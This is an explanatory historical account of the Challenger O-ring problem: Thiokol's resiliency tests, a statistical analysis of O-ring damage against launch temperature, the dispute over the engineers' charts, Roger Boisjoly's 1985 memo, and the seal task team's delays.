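The test was meant mainly to measure the secondary ring, and it left out the gas pressure that helps the primary ring seal. The missing pressure explains how shuttles could fly safely at 75°F with a ring that failed the test at that temperature. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, treat the result as proof that the rings could not seal properly even on a warm day, but a test without gas pressure cannot show that.

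The test also differed from a flight in how fast and how far the plates separated. They separated at 2.0 inches per minute, while a real joint opens at about 3.2, so the ring had more time than it would have in flight. But the distance, 0.030 inch, made the test harsher, since investigators later calculated only 0.017 inch for the secondary ring in the joint that failed on Challenger. In another test at 50°F, the engineers removed only 0.010 inch of the squeeze, and the ring kept contact.

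Because of that second test, Thiokol believed the secondary O-ring would work early in ignition, before the joint had opened far. On 9 August 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote to Jim Thomas at Marshall that the secondary should seal during the first 170 milliseconds. It was less likely to seal from 170 to 330 milliseconds, and had little chance of sealing from 330 to 600. Cold weakened this reasoning because it could delay the primary O-ring as well. Boisjoly expected a cold ring to be harder and less tightly squeezed, and to move through stiffer grease. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary took too long to seal, the secondary might already have lifted off the metal by the time the gas reached it.

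Thiokol also had evidence that the joints could seal in the cold. It had fired four test motors with O-rings at a calculated 47 to 52°F, and no gas had passed the rings. Robison and his co-authors argue that these firings were harder on the joints than a launch, because the motors lay on their sides and bounced throughout the burn. But workers had repaired holes in the putty by hand before each firing, so the tests provided little evidence of how a cold ring would perform when hit by a jet of gas.

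Accounts differ on when NASA learned of the plate test. According to Boisjoly, Thiokol's engineering managers considered the results too sensitive to release, and NASA first saw them at the flight reviews in early July. The Rogers Commission mentions a test report of 3 June and cites Russell's letter of 9 August, which answered questions from Marshall and gave the results at all three temperatures. Both accounts could be right if Thiokol presented the results in July and Marshall then asked for them in writing. The letter is the firmer evidence, and it reached Marshall more than five months before Challenger's final launch.

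Boisjoly wrote that everyone working on the joint now knew about the effect of cold. Their superiors apparently did not know about it. When Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on 19 August, they reported in one chart that the ring could not keep contact with the metal as the joint opened, but the chart gave no temperatures. Thiokol discussed resiliency with Marshall again on 10 September without mentioning temperature. The Rogers Commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, nor Jesse Moore, the head of spaceflight at headquarters, had heard of the concern.

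### The flight record

The plate test suggested that cold should matter, but before the accident neither NASA nor Thiokol compared all the flights by temperature to see whether it had mattered. The Rogers Commission did so afterwards. It counted erosion, blow-by and excessive heating as "thermal distress", and found it in the field joints of seven flights.

| Calculated joint temperature | Flight | Damage in field joints |
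|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 51-C | Erosion and blow-by in two joints |
| 57°F | 41-B | Erosion in one joint |
| 58°F | 61-C | Erosion in one joint |
| 63°F | 41-C | Heating only, in one joint |
| 70°F | STS-2 | Erosion in one joint |
| 70°F | 41-D | Erosion in one joint |
| 75°F | 61-A | Blow-by in two joints, no erosion |

All four flights launched at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with only three of the 19 inspected flights at 66°F or above. Engineers could not inspect one more flight in that warmer range, STS-4, because its boosters sank.

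If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have damage by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from the 23 inspected, and in 35 of them all four are among the seven damaged flights.

The stronger leak check could have distorted this comparison, because all four cold flights came after crews began testing field joints at 200 psi. Among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, six had damage. There are 1,365 ways to choose four flights from those 15, and only 15 of them consist entirely of damaged flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would have damage is therefore about 1.1 percent, so the change in the leak check does not account for the pattern.

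These percentages make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it was. The Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, and the line falls in a gap between the cold flights and the warmer ones. The result also counts 41-C as damaged, although gas had only heated its ring. If 41-C counts as undamaged and the comparison covers only the three coldest flights, the chance is 20 in 1,771, or again about 1.1 percent. Damage is still linked to cold, but the Commission overstated the evidence when it wrote that damage was almost certain below 65°F. If the chance of damage in the cold had been one in two, four damaged flights in a row would still happen one time in 16.

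The main objection at the time to blaming cold was flight 61-A, whose rings had let gas past at 75°F. Someone raised it in a telephone conference between Thiokol and NASA on the eve of the Challenger launch, though Boisjoly could not remember who, according to his testimony in the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. Mulloy also considered the evidence on temperature inconclusive. Damage on a warm day showed that cold was not the only cause, but it did not show that cold was harmless. Boisjoly answered that the damage was much worse on 51-C, a colder flight. The soot on 61-A was light gray and covered 30 to 40 degrees of arc around the joint, whereas on 51-C it was black and covered 80 degrees in one joint and 110 in the other.

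In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley first plotted only the seven flights with O-ring damage. The points formed a U shape with no obvious trend, because damage was high on both 51-C, at the cold end, and 61-A, at the warm end. Adding the undamaged flights put a long row of zeros on the warm side and made the effect of temperature visible. *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout by Cherry, reprints the paper's introduction. Cherry notes that the U shape depended heavily on 61-A, and asks whether people would have read the first plot correctly if that flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

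Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the temperature the Commission lists for Challenger, compared with 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. Both estimates are based on few flights, and the first required extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight.

A National Research Council panel had fitted a similar curve a year earlier, as an illustration, in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. With p as the chance that a given field joint's primary ring erodes, t as the joint temperature in °F and s as the leak-check pressure in psi, the panel's best fit was:

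ln[p/(1 − p)] = 7.8 − 0.17t + 0.0024s

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of erosion by almost a fifth. At 200 psi, the formula predicts about two eroded rings among the six field joints at 53°F, the same number as on 51-C. At 31°F it gives each joint a 95 percent chance of erosion, but with so few data the plausible range was 50 to 100 percent. The panel found a statistically significant effect for temperature but not for leak-check pressure. However, the panel counted only erosion, so it treated 61-A, the main warm-weather evidence against a temperature effect, as an undamaged flight. Dalal and his colleagues counted 61-A as damaged and still found strong evidence that temperature mattered.

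### The dispute over the charts

In *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997), Edward Tufte, who writes about the design of graphics, blamed the way Thiokol's engineers presented their evidence. They faxed NASA 13 charts, some of them written by hand that day, for the telephone conference on 27 January 1986. The table of temperatures covered four test motors and only two launches, 51-C and 61-A, so 92 percent of the launch temperatures were missing. Another chart listed blow-by but not erosion, which encouraged viewers to compare those two flights. Tufte complained that no chart showed damage against temperature for all the flights, and he thought that a single plot of this kind, using an index of damage, would have made the danger clear.

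Robison and his co-authors replied that the engineers could not have drawn this plot because they did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at past launches in September 1985, as part of a longer list of requests, but received none of the data. Even with the air temperatures, someone would have had to calculate how warm each O-ring was, as the 11-degree difference between the two on 51-C shows. This is a good answer to the charge that the engineers reasoned badly that evening, but it doesn't excuse Thiokol and NASA as organisations, which had a year after 51-C to assemble two dozen temperatures.

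In their reply, Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. That is doubtful, since the Rogers Commission's report, which Tufte names as a source, lists a joint temperature for every flight. The more important disagreement is over what to plot. Robison and colleagues say that the engineers feared blow-by, while Tufte's index combined it with erosion and heating. They are right about the engineers' concern, but looking only at blow-by weakens the statistical case for a link with cold. Gas had passed a field joint's primary ring on only two flights, one cold and one warm. The clear trend in the full record comes mostly from erosion, which the engineers considered less dangerous. Without the erosion data, the engineers had the difference in soot between those two flights and a physical reason to expect worse blow-by in the cold. That was enough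 to justify waiting for warmer weather, though probably not to convince someone who demanded proof that the joint would fail.

On the evening of 27 January, with 26 to 29°F forecast for the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching. Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* lists charts on past damage, the soot on 51-C and 61-A, the hardness of cold rubber and the resiliency results. Another chart showed that rings had not leaked at 30°F in small-scale tests, but Boisjoly dismissed these because the solid metal test block could not open like a joint. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice, and Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, asked for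 a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson again argued against launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without polling the engineers, the four senior managers decided to launch. In the statement he sent to NASA, Kilminster accepted that colder rings would take longer to seat and might let more gas past, but called the temperature data "not conclusive". Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol could not do.

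## What did Roger Boisjoly warn of in July 1985, and what did the seal task team achieve?

Roger Boisjoly had been an engineer for 25 years when Thiokol opened the burned nozzle joint from 51-B in June 1985. He worked in the company's applied mechanics group as a troubleshooter on the boosters. According to the Rogers Commission, he warned in a memo on 22 July that without a timely solution, NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor or a flight might fail. On 31 July he wrote a second memo, which did not mention the contract, to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering.

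### The memo of 31 July

The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reproduces the full text, which is less than a page long. Boisjoly wrote that Thiokol had "mistakenly accepted" that it could fly without fear of failure while it ran design studies that would eventually eliminate or at least reduce the erosion. In his view, 51-B had drastically changed that position, because the primary ring in the nozzle joint had never sealed and hot gas had eroded the secondary ring behind it.

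The secondary ring on 51-B had held, but it was a face seal, a type Boisjoly considered very safe. The secondary ring in a field joint was a bore seal, which could lose contact with the metal when the joint opened. If a primary ring in a field joint also failed to seal, he wrote, the outcome would be "a jump ball", a basketball toss that either side may win, because the secondary ring could not move as fast as the clevis opened and the gas might not push it into place. If the joint failed, he expected "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life". He also feared losing the launch pad, so he evidently expected an explosion at or near ignition.

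Boisjoly's "jump ball" meant even odds for a joint whose primary ring never sealed, not for the next launch. Thiokol believed this had happened in one nozzle joint. Boisjoly's odds for that case were worse than those Thiokol gave Marshall. Russell wrote to Marshall on 9 August that the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing during the first 170 milliseconds, when gas would normally get past a primary ring that never sealed. By his figures, the joint would probably have held. Boisjoly gave no timings or calculations in his memo.

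Russell also wrote, according to *The Challenger Accident*, that Thiokol had "no reason to suspect that the primary seal would ever fail". The Rogers Commission's summary limits this reassurance to the period after ignition. The narrower version is more believable, since Thiokol had just found a primary ring that had failed from the start.

Boisjoly asked Lund for an official team to work full time on the seals until it solved the problem, with the field joint as its first priority. Thiokol had set up an unofficial team on 19 July, but nobody had published a memo defining its purpose, and Boisjoly described it as "essentially nonexistent".

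Boisjoly did not ask Thiokol or NASA to stop flying, and he did not mention cold, so readers of the memo would not have learned from it that a winter launch was more dangerous than a summer one. He had known from tests since March that a cold ring springs back very slowly, and his remark about the clevis presumably drew on the same tests. But they had also shown the ring losing contact at 75°F, so the failure he described could happen in any weather.

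Boisjoly sent copies of the memo to B. C. Brinton, L. H. Sayer, Allan McDonald and Jack Kapp. McDonald directed the motor project at Thiokol, and Kapp, who was Boisjoly's boss, signed the memo to show that he agreed. The Online Ethics Center's captions list Brinton as a Marshall manager, which would mean that NASA had a copy. The captions seem to be mistaken, because Boisjoly recalled that his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that very few people saw it until he read it to the Rogers Commission on 25 February 1986. The Commission lists it among that day's exhibits. The commissioners had heard about the warning 11 days earlier, when Boisjoly testified behind closed doors, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026).

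### The August briefing at headquarters

NASA headquarters learned of the damage on 51-B independently of Boisjoly's memo. One of its engineers was in Utah when Thiokol opened the joint, and three days later a memo to Michael Weeks reported the burned ring. The memo also noted that Thiokol had still not answered headquarters' April 1984 order for a review of the joints. After a visit to Huntsville in July, a headquarters engineer recommended a briefing for senior officials.

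Thiokol and Marshall managers gave that briefing in Washington on 19 August. They reported that 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints had eroded. The five field-joint rings were under 5 percent of the total, but they came from four flights, more than one flight in five. Each shuttle flew with six field joints, and the failure of any one could destroy the shuttle.

The presenters ranked the field joint as their highest concern and explained that NASA no longer counted on its secondary seal. They called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" and wanted to reduce joint rotation as soon as possible. They still judged it safe to keep flying if every joint passed a leak check at 200 psi, had clean sealing surfaces and squeezed its O-rings by the required amount. These conditions made it more likely that crews would assemble a joint properly, but they did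 not stop the joint from opening at ignition, which was why the presenters distrusted the secondary seal.

They also left out the effect of cold. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete from the conclusions a sentence saying that lower temperatures made the problem worse. Mulloy said afterwards that Thiokol had never presented temperature as the most important concern about the joint. That may be true, but it is a poor reason for removing the sentence.

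Boisjoly found it "incredible" that top NASA managers later denied knowing about the seal problems. The Rogers Commission concluded that what headquarters heard in August was enough to require a correction before the next flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) disputed the Commission's emphasis on poor communication. It blamed years of bad technical decisions by managers who had the information and chose "a measured, 27-month, corrective program" over grounding the fleet. The House committee has the better case on the weak backup seal, because headquarters had been told about it plainly, but its argument does not hold for the effect of cold.

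### The team's designs and tests

Boisjoly wrote in his notebook that his memo "finally got some response". The official team first met on 15 August. Lund announced it on 20 August, the day after the briefing. Lund wrote that a leak at any joint would be catastrophic and asked for short-term and long-term solutions.

The team had five full-time engineers, including Boisjoly, at a company with about 2,500. *The Challenger Accident* says Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, led it. The Online Ethics Center instead names D. M. Ketner, a supervisor in gas dynamics, which is probably right, since Ebeling testified only that he "used to sit in on" the task force because Russell worked for him.

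By the end of August, Thiokol had sent NASA 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. The most promising was the "capture feature", a lip on the tang that hooks over the inner leg of the clevis and keeps the two from bending apart. NASA was already developing it for a lighter motor case wound from fibre. In July, before the official team existed, Marshall had ordered 72 steel case segments with this feature. But the plan presented in Washington allowed 27 months, until about November 1987, for long-term changes.

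Arnold Thompson wanted to act sooner. On 22 August he wrote to a project engineer that the seal problem had "lately become acute" while flights were continuing. He recommended using the thickest shims that would fit and replacing the 0.280-inch O-rings with 0.292-inch ones. In his worked example, the two changes together nearly doubled the squeeze on the ring. The thicker ring would also leave more rubber for the gas to burn through. He admitted that even these simple measures would take a lot of effort.

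The Rogers Commission asked Thompson why Thiokol had not switched to the larger ring. He said the factory joints, which Thiokol closed before shipping the segments, used the same O-rings. Thiokol heated these joints to 325°F to cure the insulation, which could make a thicker ring expand and overfill its groove. Arthur Walker, a commissioner, pointed out that the field joints could have used a different ring. Thompson replied that some people feared workers would confuse two rings of nearly the same size. That risk was real, but inspectors could have managed it, and it was small compared with the one Lund had just called catastrophic.

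In its plan of 30 August, Thiokol finally proposed the "referee" test to settle how far the joint opened. The first test had shown the joint opening eight years earlier.

In early October, Boisjoly described the joint to about 130 seal experts at a Society of Automotive Engineers conference. *The Challenger Accident* presents this as Marshall's effort to speed up the work. Boisjoly wrote that Marshall had ordered him to discuss improving the joint without saying how urgently it needed fixing. He asked the experts for suggestions and offered to pay for help, but nobody spoke. He did not blame them, because the gaps he showed were about ten times worse than anything they had dealt with.

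By December the team's tests had produced little. According to Thiokol's monthly report, the team had run one hot-gas test, and the first results suggested that the test chamber needed to be redesigned. Russell told the Rogers Commission that the team had also run cold-gas tests and fired some small motors. The team hoped to try a fix in Qualification Motor 5, a full-size ground-test motor that would also include the capture feature. Marshall and Thiokol had postponed that firing by several months, partly to prepare changes that might reduce erosion, and eventually set it for 13 February 1986. On 13 January, Boisjoly noted in his log that resiliency tests requested in September were scheduled for that month. Two weeks later, Marshall asked him to quantify the danger of cold, and he said he could not.

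### Why the work went slowly

Ebeling began his report to McDonald on 1 October with the word "HELP!" and wrote that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". Only eight to ten engineers were committed to it. The people assigned from manufacturing and quality control wanted to help but had other work, and colleagues outside the team were "generating plenty of resistance". The engineers were producing more paperwork than data. Another project engineer complained the same day of being "hog-tied by paperwork" and asked for authority to bypass some of it.

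On 3 October the team took its complaints to Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes. Boisjoly described the meeting in an angry activity report the next day. Kilminster asked for examples, then told the engineers to press other departments for support and "nurse" each task through. Boisjoly wrote that there weren't enough people to do this. Several members had asked for a manufacturing engineer, a quality engineer, a safety engineer and four to six technicians of their own, but Kilminster thought this was unnecessary.

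Boisjoly's examples were small. A purchase request passed through six to eight people before anyone placed the order. The laboratory had been waiting since 15 September for a function generator, which produces electrical test signals. The engineering department did not finish the paperwork until 24 September, and ten days later the instrument had still not arrived. A wait of less than three weeks is normal in a large company and does not suggest sabotage. But it does show that Thiokol was using its usual purchasing process to buy equipment for a problem it considered potentially catastrophic.

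He ended by complaining that management seemed to think the motor programme was "ours for sure and the customer be damned". He gave the report to his boss's secretary, received no comments, and never learned whether its contents went any higher.

Thiokol's contract gave it little reason to hurry its work on the seals. A sociologist quoted in *The Challenger Accident* calculated that incentive fees for saving money and delivering on time could reach 14 percent of the contract's value, but the safety fee only 1 percent. Thiokol faced a large penalty for a lost mission but none for a damaged O-ring. When Challenger was lost, NASA was considering paying the company an incentive fee of $75 million, close to the maximum. The House committee also found that NASA's contracts mostly rewarded saving money and meeting schedules.

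Thiokol was paying for the redesign itself. To get more money from NASA, it would have had to submit an engineering change request. Members of the team said afterwards that this would have meant admitting that Thiokol's design had failed. Such an admission would have done the company more harm after 26 December, when NASA issued rules for competitors who wanted to build some of the motors. The rules assumed that the existing joint worked and offered no money for redesigning it. NASA wanted a second supplier mainly because of pressure from Congress and Thiokol's rivals, not because of the O-rings.

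These incentives explain why few managers would have felt any urgency, but no document shows a Thiokol manager holding back money or staff because of them. The incentives also can't explain Marshall's behaviour. Jerry Peoples, a Marshall engineer, told an interviewer for the Rogers Commission that the center had organised its own seal group at a "low level", and that managers listened politely to the group's briefings but sometimes seemed bored.

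Marshall's managers replied that they had pressed Thiokol to move faster. James Kingsbury, the center's director of science and engineering, wrote to Mulloy in September that the seal work did not appear to be getting the priority he gave it. Marshall staff spoke with the team every week, met with it every few weeks and regularly sent experts to Utah. Some offered to help it get more authority and resources. Jim Smith, a Marshall motor official, said he would have supported the team if it had asked to delay flights. He and his colleagues said they had never seen the memos in which Ebeling and Boisjoly expressed alarm.

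Nothing contradicts Marshall's account of the memos, which were internal to Thiokol, but Marshall did know that the work was going badly. Ebeling wrote that Marshall was "correct in stating that we do not know how to run a development program", so someone at Marshall had already told Thiokol this. *The Challenger Accident* also reports that Marshall's technical staff knew about the team's trouble with money and purchasing. Marshall apparently did not hear that some of the engineers feared losing a crew.

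### The closing of the problem reports

Marshall tracked unsolved problems in a system that required monthly reports and a new review before every flight. In December 1985 Kingsbury, who had complained in September that the seals lacked priority, asked Thiokol to reduce the number of old problems on the list. Russell wrote to McDonald on 6 December with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring entries, including the team's work and its plans for tests. McDonald forwarded the request to Lawrence Wear, Marshall's manager for the motor, on 10 December, according to the Rogers Commission (*The Challenger Accident* gives 12 December). McDonald noted that a full solution was still some time away.

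Marshall's staff recorded the request on 18 December. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, they marked the problem's entries "closed", including the one with the launch constraint that Mulloy had imposed after 51-B. The task team kept working, and William Rogers asked Russell why anyone would close a problem that engineers were still trying to fix. Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Robert Rummel, another commissioner, suspected that somebody did not want to be bothered with reviewing the O-rings before every flight.

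Mulloy and Wear called the closure a mistake. They said they had rejected Thiokol's request because the problem was not solved, but that the people who ran the tracking system had entered it as closed while the letter was still under review. Mulloy said this was why the launch constraint did not come up in the reviews for Challenger. His explanation is only partly convincing, because the final review at headquarters took place on 15 January, eight days before the entry that closed the problem. The entry of 18 December might have misled the quality staff who checked the list, but Mulloy already knew about the constraint.

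Closing the reports removed one of the few remaining occasions when someone outside the booster project might have asked why the constraint was there. The repair work continued, and Mulloy would very likely have waived the constraint again even if the reports had stayed open, since he had waived it for six flights in a row.

### What the engineers said later

Ebeling told the Rogers Commission that he had thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. He had said so to members of the task team. When commissioner Eugene Covert asked whether he had voiced this concern, Ebeling replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In mid-January the team briefed Thiokol's managers and Marshall on its work and schedules without suggesting that the joint was too dangerous to fly.

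Ebeling's daughter Leslie, who also worked at Thiokol, recalled in the Michigan Public article that he drove her to work on the morning of the launch, beating his hands on the dashboard and saying that everyone was going to die. She gave this account 40 years later, but it fits his "HELP!" report and his testimony.

The Washington Post interviewed Russell and Kilminster for an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster* (2026). Kilminster, now 91, said he was "haunted" by his part in the launch decision but felt people had wrongly singled him out. He said he would have opposed the launch if he had known how much colder the O-rings were than the air. Russell replied that the air temperature alone had been enough to make him want a delay. He also remembered a strong desire at Thiokol to please NASA when the agency seemed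 about to invite competitors. That memory is hard to reconcile with Boisjoly's complaint in October that managers took the contract for granted, unless NASA's plans for a second supplier had changed the managers' minds by January.

Boisjoly, who died in 2012, told the reporter Howard Berkes in 1987 that he had no regrets, because the engineers had been talking to the people with the power to stop the launch. Russell, who has been visiting NASA centers since April 2025 to talk about the accident, said in both articles that he wished he had spoken up when the call with NASA resumed and Thiokol's managers approved the launch. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Stanley Reinartz of Marshall asked at that point whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.
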